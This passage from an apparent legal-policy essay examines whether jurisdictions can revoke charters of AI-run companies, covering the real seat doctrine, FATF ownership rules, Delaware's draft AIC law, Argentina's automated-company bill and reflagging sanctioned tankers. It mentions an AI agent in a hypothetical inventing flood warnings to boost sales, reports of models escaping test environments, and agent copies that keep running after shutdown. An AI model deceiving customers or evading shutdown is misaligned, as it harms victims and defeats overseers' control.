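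A better test of LoPucki's claim is a rule that lets a country refuse foreign charters. Under the real seat doctrine, which several European countries have followed, a business must incorporate in the country where its central administration is. If its charter is from another country, the courts treat it as unincorporated, so a business gains nothing by moving its charter unless it moves its management too.

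LoPucki thinks this doctrine matters little in practice, because treaties have created so many exceptions to it. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register the branch of a British-chartered company that did all its business in Denmark, even though the arrangement avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Germany cannot apply the doctrine to companies from other EU countries, and LoPucki believes a 1954 treaty probably protects American companies too. A company from a country without this protection could move its registration to a country that has it.

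Later events suggest that the doctrine still has some force. British companies lost their protection under EU law at the end of 2020, when the Brexit transition period expired. In 2021 a Munich appeals court held that a British limited company managed from Germany no longer counted as a limited company under German law. Its British charter was still valid, but the court did not give it full effect. A large country can evidently refuse foreign charters without other countries' agreement.

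The doctrine would be awkward to apply to an AI-run entity, however. A court has to find where the company is managed, and software on rented servers in three countries may have no such place. If the company has an owner, the court might use the owner's home instead. Treating the company as unincorporated is also a weaker threat when there is nobody to hold personally liable.

The history of financial secrecy fits poorly with LoPucki's prediction that competition will end in no meaningful regulation. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) tracked the law on secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015 even the worst had stricter laws than most of the best had in 1990. The large economies tightened their laws first, and most offshore centres lagged behind them in 2000. By 2015 the offshore centres had overtaken most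 other jurisdictions, largely because the large economies and international bodies had pressured them. The centres kept tightening their rules while competing for customers. These findings cover only the laws on paper, not whether the people who sell companies obey them.

### The ownership standard and who obeys it

Most of the pressure came through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members include the leading financial powers, and more than 180 countries have committed to its standards. One standard concerns the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, however many other companies stand in between. Under this standard, countries should ensure that their authorities can obtain accurate and timely information about that person.

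The FATF's definition of a beneficial owner assumes that every company has one. An ownerless company run by software would have to admit that it had none or falsely name one. LoPucki thinks disclosure is still the best available way to detect such companies, because investigators could check whether the named person plausibly controls the business. Investigators of ordinary financial crime report that front men usually confess when police confront them.

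For years, hardly any registry collected this information, so the standard depended on corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to find out whether these firms asked for proof of identity. *Global Shell Games* reports 7,466 email requests to 3,773 providers in 182 countries (LoPucki gives 7,462 requests in 181 countries). The researchers invented 21 consultants who wanted a company in order to reduce taxes, limit liability and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what the company would cost and what documents the provider needed.

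The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to providers, so that differences in the replies would reflect differences in the emails. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Another customer worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, and a third worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia and came from a country associated with terrorism. Other versions cited the FATF rule, warned of penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Two people coded each reply separately. A reply counted as fully compliant only if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

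Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers expressed this as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before being offered an untraceable company. The worldwide count was about 12.

Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the rich countries that had written them. A customer would have needed to approach more than 25 providers in offshore centres to find one that broke the rules, against about 10 in OECD countries. American providers accounted for much of the problem. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the providers that replied asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 American providers met the full standard. Several countries that license and inspect providers had almost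 perfect records, so the rule works where a government enforces it.

Providers took little notice of risk. In the international sample, they made an offer with no identity check in reply to 8.7% of baseline emails and 8.9% of those from the customer with the corruption profile. The figure fell to 5.4% for the terrorism profile. Telling providers about the rule, or about penalties for breaking it, made no overall difference. However, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in tax havens responded to mentions of international law.

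Offering extra money had a less clear effect than the researchers' summary suggests. The share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, as it would if bribery worked. But the share that led to an offer of service with no identity check also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, while more providers refused or did not answer. The money may have tempted some providers and put off others.

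According to LoPucki, Jason Sharman, one of the three researchers, had found in an earlier experiment that anonymous bank accounts were harder to get than anonymous companies. Sharman approached 54 providers in 22 countries and received 45 valid replies. Seventeen providers would form a company without independent proof of identity, but only two of those would also supply an anonymous bank account. But he then bought a Nevada company whose papers did not mention him, and opened an account for it at one of America's five largest banks using a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address.

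In 2020 and 2021 the team repeated the main experiment with about 5,400 new approaches. The 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues compares the results of the two rounds as percentages of all approaches.

| Provider's response | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
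| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

A decade of stricter law had produced no visible improvement. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the second search for providers was more thorough and some firms had entered or left the business. These changes could easily explain the small rise in offers with no identity check, but they are less likely to have hidden a large improvement.

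They also compared countries' laws with providers' behaviour in the first round. Providers in countries with stricter laws tended to be more careful, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The United States was the most important exception, with much worse practice than its laws would suggest.

None of the invented customers claimed to be an AI, so the experiment did not test how providers would treat one. It is more useful for estimating how many providers an AI would have to contact. An entity needs only one provider to agree, and software can send emails almost for free. If the share of providers offering untraceable companies fell from 10% to 2%, a customer would need to send about 50 emails instead of 10, which might discourage a busy criminal but not an AI system. Average compliance therefore matters much less than whether any careless providers remain.

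### Pressure on registries, and two recent changes in the law

Since a few careless providers are enough, the FATF puts pressure on whole countries. It publishes a list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, and a shorter blacklist of those it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran. Banks elsewhere tend to examine customers from listed countries more closely, which causes those customers delays and expense. A charter from a small financial centre on one of these lists is therefore less valuable to buyers, which reduces what the centre gains by holding out.

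The Cayman Islands and Ras Al Khaimah, which LoPucki had ranked as the jurisdictions most hospitable to algorithmic entities, both came under this pressure. The FATF put the Cayman Islands on the grey list in 2021 and removed them in 2023, after they had shown, among other things, that they penalized companies for filing false ownership information. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Ras Al Khaimah, was on the list from 2022 to 2024. Both worked to get off the list, but they still sell charters to foreigners. The FATF wanted better information about who owned the companies and did not ask them to stop selling charters.

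Listing is less of a threat to a country that others cannot easily avoid dealing with. A 2016 FATF evaluation found serious gaps in American rules on company ownership, but the United States has never been on the grey list. Findley and colleagues call this a double standard.

American law has since changed twice. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make companies disclose their beneficial owners had been stuck in Congress for years, and one forecast had given an earlier version a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, and companies began reporting to the Treasury in 2024. So the country LoPucki called the largest supplier of anonymous companies did act against its own industry. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. A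 Cayman company that registers to trade in Texas may now have to report its owners even though a Delaware company doing the same business does not.

Britain, by contrast, has tightened its rules. It was an early supporter of public ownership registers, but nobody checked the entries, and Findley and colleagues found a "Mr Jesus Christ" who gave his country of residence as Heaven. Since November 2025, new directors and controlling owners have had to verify their identities, and existing ones had a transition period to do so. This should remove invented people from the register, and it makes it harder for an AI system to obtain a British charter without human help.

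A passport check does much less against a real person who acts as a front, because it confirms that a director exists but not that she makes any of the decisions. British law requires at least one human director, but LoPucki notes that two corporate directors could outvote that person, and that a controlling shareholder can usually replace a nominee who disobeys. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) examines how people abuse the trade in such nominees to hide who owns a company.

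## The Delaware and Argentine proposals for AI-run companies

An AI-run entity needs a nominee director only where the law requires a human manager. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed dropping that requirement for some companies. Delaware's proposal is more useful here because it specifies how the state could revoke the charter of an AI-managed company.

### The Delaware draft

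In July 2025 Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to design a trial of AI agents, software that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Spotlight Delaware names a corporate lawyer, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, as the main drafter of the bill that followed. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in its 2 June version, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials may waive some rules for approved applicants.

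An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent runs the business without routine human supervision and must record every action. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the company in the meantime and appoint a new agent within 30 days. If the AIC has gone 30 days without an agent, a court may dissolve it.

The draft blocks the ownerless company that Bayern described. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and its operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so two AICs cannot own each other. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and no clause requires a human to own that LLC, so the committee that screens applicants would have to ask whether a human owns it.

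The member must also keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $50,000 and an AIC owes $30,000. Its assets must exceed $80,000, and at least $50,000 of them must be cash or securities it can sell quickly. The AIC must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. If it falls short, the member must pay in more, and creditors can enforce that duty.

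Apart from that duty, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts or for what the agent does. The member can lose that protection if the AIC was short of capital at the time, or if the member used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The member also loses it by letting the AIC trade outside its stated purpose, if the member knew or should have known it was doing so.

AICs could deal only with companies and other organizations, and could not do banking. Before entering each new relationship, an AIC would have to disclose that the trial is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, and that any dispute would go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Each trial could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close after 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

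A clause in § 8005 requires applicants to swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the software agent itself when the test ends, or sooner if officials suspend or revoke it. This goes further than the off-switch that Alexander and Simon found in company law, which ends only the company. But the clause requires only an oath, not a demonstration. No other clause expressly orders the member to shut the agent down after a revocation, though the oath plainly implies that the member will.

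### How Delaware could end an AIC

| Route | Who can use it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator's order (§ 8009) | The Secretary of State or a designee | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the act, an unfair or deceptive practice, a crime, activity outside the approved scope, or harm to Delaware or its residents |
| Court order (§ 81-601) | A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General | Cause, such as too little capital, no agent for 30 days, activity outside the stated purpose, or unlawful activity |
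| Member's decision (§ 81-601) | The member | None needed |
| Loss of the member (§ 81-601) | Nobody has to act | The AIC has no member |

The administrator can act the fastest. She may act immediately, even against conduct that has not yet happened, and may both remove the AIC from the sandbox and order it dissolved. The participant can appeal to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal to a judge. That makes revocation quick at home, but a foreign court might be less willing to respect an order that no judge has reviewed.

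Delaware can also weaken an AIC without dissolving it. An AIC that has not paid its $1,000 annual tax cannot bring a case in the state's courts. Under the draft, the Court of Chancery is the only place to settle disputes over an AIC's approved business. Customers of an AIC that owes the tax could therefore stop paying their bills without much fear of a lawsuit.

These powers suit a case in which Delaware wants the AIC shut down, but they fit less well if the request comes from country B because the AIC is defrauding people there. The administrator's grounds for acting refer to Delaware and US criminal law and to harm to Delaware residents, but not to foreign law or foreign victims. She could still act on the ground that the conduct was contrary to public policy, or treat it as an American crime. B's regulator could apply to the Court of Chancery only if the AIC owed it money. Delaware could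 become the holdout if it did nothing.

### What a revoked company could still do

The draft does not expressly provide for any of the four ways of moving a company that LoPucki described. It has no rules on merging an AIC, converting it into another kind of company or transferring it abroad. That probably blocks the methods that need a statute to authorize them, though less firmly than an express ban would. Delaware's LLC law lets many other kinds of entity convert into LLCs, and it is unclear from the draft whether an AIC could do this as a first step toward moving.

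Under § 81-602, a dissolved AIC may still transfer property and keep operating for as long as is reasonably necessary to get the best value for its assets. Most company laws allow something similar, because creditors recover more from a working business than from a closed one. But the draft does not restrict who may buy the assets, so the buyer could be a new company with the same owner. The sandbox rules take priority over this part of the draft, so the administrator could probably order all trading to stop, but no clause requires her to.

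Before an AIC is dissolved, the member or the agent itself can decide to pay surplus money out to the member, provided the AIC stays adequately capitalized, so some of the value may already be gone by dissolution. The member may also own the software, since the draft doesn't require the AIC to own its agent. Nor does the draft stop a member whose AIC has been revoked from running the same agent through another company.

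That other company might not need to be foreign. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the proposal by citing a 2023 essay in which Nay found nothing in several states' laws that clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI legal services, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Revocation would take away the AIC's special liability shield, but if they are right about existing law, its owner could move the AI-run business into an ordinary LLC.

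The draft also lets the sandbox committee make agreements with foreign regulators (§ 8012). Both of its examples would extend recognition: one would let Delaware's participants operate abroad, and the other would admit entities that other jurisdictions have authorized. The clause seems broad enough to cover agreements on withdrawal too. Two regulators could promise that if one revoked a company's authorization, the other would do the same and refuse any successor entity running the same agent. Without such a promise, every new agreement would add another regulator that has to be persuaded separately to withdraw recognition.

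### A hypothetical revocation

Suppose the draft has become law and Tidewell, the invented forecasting company, is now a Delaware AIC. Its member is an ordinary Delaware LLC owned by the same woman as before. Tidewell sells forecasts to farming companies in Delaware and in country B. It has $60,000 in a Delaware bank and $90,000 in a bank in B, and it owes its suppliers $30,000. Delaware requires a minimum capital of $50,000.

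The Secretary of State learns that Tidewell's agent has been inventing flood warnings to sell more forecasts. On Monday she revokes Tidewell's authorization and orders the company dissolved. Tidewell now exists only to settle its affairs, which the LLC must do. If the LLC also switches off the agent and its owner accepts the loss, the revocation has worked within a day.

But suppose she wants to carry on. On Tuesday she forms a company in country C and puts $20,000 into it. The new company uses the money to buy Tidewell's contracts in B and its forecasting data, and she starts a copy of the agent at the new company. Customers in B who agree to the transfer get their next forecast from the new company and may notice only a different name on the invoice.

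Tidewell now has $170,000. It pays its suppliers and has $140,000 left for the LLC, which can invest the money in the new company. This takes months, because a formal notice to known creditors must give them at least 120 days to make a claim. But Tidewell could have paid out almost $70,000 before the order without breaking the capital rule.

Delaware's Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver, an outsider who would take over from the LLC and could cancel a sale that had not yet gone through. The LLC irrevocably accepted the authority of Delaware's courts when it became the member, so a judge could also order it to bring back the money from B and penalize it for refusing. These are advantages over a company with no owner, but they help less if the woman lives in C and the LLC has nothing in Delaware to seize.

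Other recognisers have to take the remaining steps. The bank in B might freeze the account if it knew about the order, but the draft doesn't require anyone to tell it. Delaware officials may, but don't have to, share records with foreign regulators that supervise the participant. The registry in C has no reason to connect its new company with Tidewell unless somebody tells it which agent the company runs. Delaware could fix much of this by requiring AICs to list their foreign accounts and regulators in advance, and by notifying the relevant banks and regulators on the day of a revocation.

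### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's proposal is part of a much larger bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Federico Sturzenegger, President Javier Milei's minister of deregulation, wrote it. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes article 14, which defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. If its systems cause harm, the company pays from its own assets.

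The government's descriptions of the bill differ from its text. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* describes the original aim as companies that were fully automated or controlled by AI. But under article 14, eligibility depends on whether a company has staff, not on who makes its decisions. The article could therefore cover a business in which a human owner directs a few AI agents, but not an AI-run firm with 200 employees.

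The power to put an AI in charge apparently came from a part of the Argentine bill outside article 14. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* summarizes an analysis by University of Buenos Aires researchers, who found that the version sent to the Senate allowed AI agents to replace humans on boards. Deleting article 14 alone might therefore leave AI-run companies legal.

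Sturzenegger told senators that an automated company was a subtype of the *sociedad anónima*, the ordinary Argentine stock corporation, with all the same duties, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). But the definition MDZ quotes covers every type of company in the bill. The difference matters to anyone trying to find the people behind an automated company, because some types have fewer formalities than others.

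The bill ran into trouble in the Senate. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. She spoke of "physical" responsible persons and human control, but said that the managing body should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If the final wording allows that, an AI-run company could satisfy the rule by appointing a company whose own human director does nothing. Delaware's draft has a similar weakness because the member can be an LLC.

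Bullrich's offer did not satisfy the opponents. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports that in September more than thirty organizations asked the Senate to delete article 14 and to rewrite article 102 so that a human would have to approve any significant company action taken through AI. They noted that Sturzenegger himself had called the plan an experiment, and that the government had rejected all seventeen minimum conditions put to it in June. Argentina's main industrial association had already asked the government to withdraw the automated company.

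The bill has a second new form, the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which operates through rules written into software on a blockchain. The drafters were more careful about foreign opinion with this form. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies inspectorate, told senators that only DAOs willing to identify all their owners could register, and that his office had worked with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency to follow FATF standards. So before the bill reached a vote, the pressure that changed the Cayman Islands' rules had already influenced who must be named as an owner, but not whether an AI may be in charge.

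Revocation also depends on someone monitoring the company. According to La Nación's *Senado*, the bill would concentrate state supervision on companies that offer shares to the public or affect an important public interest. Regulators might not examine an automated company outside those groups until a victim complained.

In early October the bill was still before the Senate. The ordinary legislative year ended on 30 November, and Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* explains that the president sets the agenda for any extra session. If the bill were still pending, Milei could put it on that agenda before the new year, but his allies would have to agree on who must be responsible.

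### What the hosts hope to earn

Delaware has an unusually large financial interest in selling charters. Taxes and fees from more than two million companies bring it over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware reports that when Patibanda-Sanchez presented the plan in June, she said a new kind of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". She had told AI leaders that "Delaware is where you want to be" in *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, the state's announcement of the 2025 resolution.

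Investors have encouraged such proposals. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban urged any governor who wanted more revenue to let people incorporate using an AI agent and stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money. "First to market makes a killing," he wrote, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Meyer replied, "On it!" and linked to Delaware's plan. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* reports that the entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman told Argentine senators their bill could give the country an important institutional and economic advantage. He also said that such companies needed more regulation than traditional ones.

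Delaware also faces pressure from rival states. Texas and Nevada have changed their laws to attract companies and have won several prominent ones from Delaware, according to the law firm Fasken in *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Fasken concludes that Delaware or another jurisdiction might pass an AIC law more for the revenue than for any legal or technical reason.

The sandbox would earn Delaware very little. At $1,000 each, it would take 20,000 AICs to add 1% to what the state already collects from companies, and a committee would have to approve every one. AICs would bring in significant revenue only if legislators later made them a permanent part of Delaware law, which Patibanda-Sanchez has said is the goal if the trial goes well. During the trial, an official who closed a dangerous AIC would cost Delaware $1,000 a year. If thousands of AICs were paying and their owners could easily move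 to Texas, the same official would have to weigh each closure against the effect on Delaware's reputation with the other owners.

This is good evidence that officials want the business, but there is less evidence of demand. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobby had asked for the sandbox. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has set prices and hired staff since April, with no AIC law in force. Delaware's terms, the first offer in this competition, are also stricter than those for an ordinary LLC, which has no minimum capital and can sell to anyone. LoPucki's worry would therefore apply more to the second or third jurisdiction, which could copy the liability shield and drop the capital rule.

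Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue for moving first on different grounds. If the United States doesn't give AI-run companies a place to register where they can be held accountable, they argue, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. This is plausible for some businesses, such as a legitimate company that wants a clear rule on who is liable, but less convincing for those whose charters are most likely to need revoking. A founder who wants anonymity will not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General, and will still be able to buy a charter elsewhere.

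### States that refuse AI personhood

Other American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, along with animals and natural features. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood.

These laws probably don't already bar recognition of an AIC, because the AIC is a company, and the company, not the software, owns the property and makes the contracts. iProfesional makes the same point about Argentina's bill, under which the AI would have no legal personality of its own. Delaware's draft blurs the distinction slightly by defining "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. An official in Utah could cite that definition, but it concerns who runs the company and does not give the agent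 property or rights.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would come closer, because it would prohibit AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. The ban might not affect a Delaware company, though, since under the internal affairs doctrine Delaware law determines who may manage it. Ohio would do better to refuse AICs permission to do business in the state, but they could still operate in other states.

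Congress could settle the question for every American state. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Meyer in late October. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, due by 9 November. He feared that the AIC would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests could use Delaware's rules to shut out competitors. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) quotes Meyer asking in response why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election.

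The inquiry may not outlast Comer's time as chair. Democrats take control of the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). But Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative in Delaware, shares some of Comer's doubts and said that a federal takeover of company law could kill the state's incorporation business. Congress may therefore be able to block charters within the United States, though its laws would not stop the Cayman Islands or Argentina from issuing their own.

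### Critics of the Delaware plan, and the replies

Most critics in the United States have focused on liability. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects the liability shield to be too generous, with no good policy reason for it. Burns thinks the shield will encourage people to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability falls when an AI misbehaves, not to remove it.

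The text partly supports her. Much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its acts. A victim could use those presumptions against the AIC. The draft is less clear about who pays if the damage comes to $2 million and the AIC has $80,000. Under one clause, the AIC's debts are its own and not the member's. But the member must also keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities, and creditors can enforce that duty, so on a literal reading the member would have to put in the missing money. A court might have to decide which rule prevails. Even if the victims won, they could collect only what the member had, and the member may be an LLC with far less than $2 million. The answer to Hoffman depends heavily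 on how much money the committee expects applicants themselves to have.

Fasken also objects that managers behave partly because they could lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and an AI manager has none of these to lose. Money cannot fully solve this problem, so revocation matters more for an AIC than for an ordinary company, because it replaces some of the threats that would restrain a human. Fasken also asks what would happen to an AIC's contracts if officials shut it down. The draft partly addresses this by requiring applicants to submit a plan for meeting or transferring their obligations after a revocation. The plan protects customers, but it also gives the owner a ready-made way to move the business to a successor entity.

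Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said in September that Delaware had no overarching plan for the fallout from AI-governed companies. By then, AI companies had disclosed dozens of incidents, including some in which models escaped from test environments. Stephanie Hansen, a Democratic state senator, had welcomed the sandbox in 2025 as a way to put Delaware ahead of other states. She later said the incidents gave her "a lot of pause".

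Supporters answer that waiting has drawbacks too. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be irresponsible for Delaware, the leading state for company formation, to ignore the subject. Krista Griffith, a state representative who helped oversee the drafting, points out that AICs would not deal with the general public and says that an attorney would review their logs. The June text requires the logs but does not mention an attorney, so the draft may have changed since. In late October the AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the bill to Meyer or the legislature. Legislators return in January 2027, and the bill will need three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

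Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, rejects the comparison with escaped models because those incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is fair, but Delaware's rules rely on technical control for the requirement that matters most for revocation, that the member be able to terminate the agent. The Buenos Aires researchers warn that AI systems can be copied and run in several places at once, so a member could in good faith switch off the only copy it knew about while another kept trading.

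## Oil tankers that change flags after losing registration

Ship registries have struck off large numbers of oil tankers since late 2024, whereas neither Delaware nor Argentina has an AI-run company to strike off yet. Governments had sanctioned the tankers for carrying Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan oil. Once a registry removed a tanker, its owner had to register it in another state, sail it under a false registration, or stop trading. Many of the tankers were soon sailing again under another flag.

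### What a flag does for a ship

The high seas belong to no country, so states need another way to decide whose law applies on a ship there. The *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* does this by giving ships a nationality. Under article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. Article 92 gives that state, called the flag state, exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, with few exceptions. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register and exercise effective control over its ships. Most of these rules also apply in a country's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from its coast.

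Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or certain illegal broadcasting, or that the ship is hiding that it shares the warship's nationality or has no nationality. Any navy that meets a ship that has lost its flag may therefore board it. Banks and courts may refuse to deal with a company that has lost its charter, but the loss does not entitle every foreign state to stop it.

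Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces the phrase to a 1956 draft by the UN's International Law Commission, which made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. A diplomatic conference dropped that condition two years later. In a 1999 case, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the nationality of a ship called the Saiga because the ship had no genuine link to its flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states do their duty and does not let other states challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control can report it to the flag state.

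Recognition of ships is therefore almost automatic, as it is for companies under the internal affairs doctrine. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho wants an exception for "flags of deceit", a term from the shipping journal Lloyd's List for states that knowingly help sanctioned tankers operate. He thinks such a registration stays valid, but that other states may reject the flag state's claim to exclusive control. The Munich court did something similar when it gave a British company's valid charter less than full effect. The Saiga judgment is an obstacle to this argument, and he concedes that it may be hard to prove that a state is unwilling, rather than unable, to control its ships.

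### Registries open to foreign owners

An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships. Panama's dates from 1925. After the Second World War, Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted many shipowners with low taxes and light regulation. By 2024, open registries held more than 70% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity. Owners typically pay a registration fee and a yearly charge that rises with the ship's size, so small states can earn money from ships that never visit them.

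The three largest open registries are Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama. PortNews' *Marshall Islands overtakes Panama to become No 2 ship registry by tonnage* (2026) lists them at 315 million, 209 million and 202 million gross tons (a measure of ships' internal volume) in August 2026. Panama's government runs its own registry, but some states use contractors. International Registries, a private American firm, has helped run the Marshall Islands' registers of ships and companies since 1990.

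Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that the open registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands have good reputations despite their limited resources, because they can hire inspectors and expel bad ships. But a registry that expels a ship loses its fees, and a rival may take the ship in, as may also happen when one of an AI-run entity's ten hosts expels it.

### Where the struck-off tankers went

These ships belong to what officials call the shadow fleet, a group of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. It grew quickly after December 2022, when Western governments capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel. Estimates of its size vary. The insurer Allianz counted about 600 tankers in 2025, which it put at 17% of the world's tanker fleet. The shipbroker BRS counted 1,140, or just over 18%. The percentages are close despite the different counts, so the two must be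 using different totals for the world's fleet.

Panama acted on the largest scale. A decree of October 2024 let it remove sanctioned ships faster, and it removed 107 in the first six months, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Moves to Revoke Registry from Three Tankers Sanctioned by U.S*. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank that tracks Russian fuel exports, reports that Barbados and Palau followed by removing every sanctioned shadow tanker, and that Panama cut the number under its own flag by almost two-thirds from May 2025.

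Panama cancelled the registrations of six tankers between January and August 2026, on dates that ABC Color's *Panamá expulsa de su marina mercante a 3 buques sancionados por EEUU* (2026) gives for each ship. Britain still listed them as Panamanian when it sanctioned them that October. By then, shipping databases showed one under the flag of Barbados, one under Cameroon's, two with unknown flags, and two under false Cameroonian flags. Such databases can be months out of date, as Britain's mistake suggests, so they give only a rough idea of what removal achieved.

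Barbados is on that list even though it had supposedly cleared its register of sanctioned ships. Another tanker, the Starway, moved from Panama's registry to Barbados's in September 2026, a month before the United States sanctioned the ship. A registry that expels every sanctioned ship can still accept ships that other governments are about to sanction.

Some tankers changed flags repeatedly. The Maritime Executive's *CREA*, an account of the think tank's report, describes 72 ships that ended up under the Russian flag. After governments sanctioned them, they changed flags about every three to four months, roughly three times as often as before, until they reached Russia's register. These ships are unlikely to be typical, since the group excludes any that found a stable flag elsewhere. An extreme case is the tanker once called the Boracay, which has had at least nine names and has sailed under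 the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Gabon and several other places.

Investigators can follow such a ship through every change of name, owner and flag because its hull keeps the same number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. A successor entity has no such number linking it to the AI system that ran the old company. An equivalent would have to attach to the software, which is much easier to copy or alter than a hull.

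Withdrawing recognition from sanctioned tankers may have hurt Panama's registry, but the registry's total losses overstate the harm. Its director told legislators in September 2026 that it had lost 15% of its tonnage and more than 650 ships in a year, which he attributed to raising the fleet's standards. Detentions in China also drove ships away. PortNews' *Panama flag shrinks 3.3% as China PSC detentions hit 274* (2026) reports that Chinese ports detained more Panamanian ships in April and May 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Departures of larger cargo ships rose from under 40 a month early in the year to 150 in May, with some moving to Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Most of those owners had probably done nothing wrong and wanted a flag that caused less trouble in China.

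### The rise of false flags

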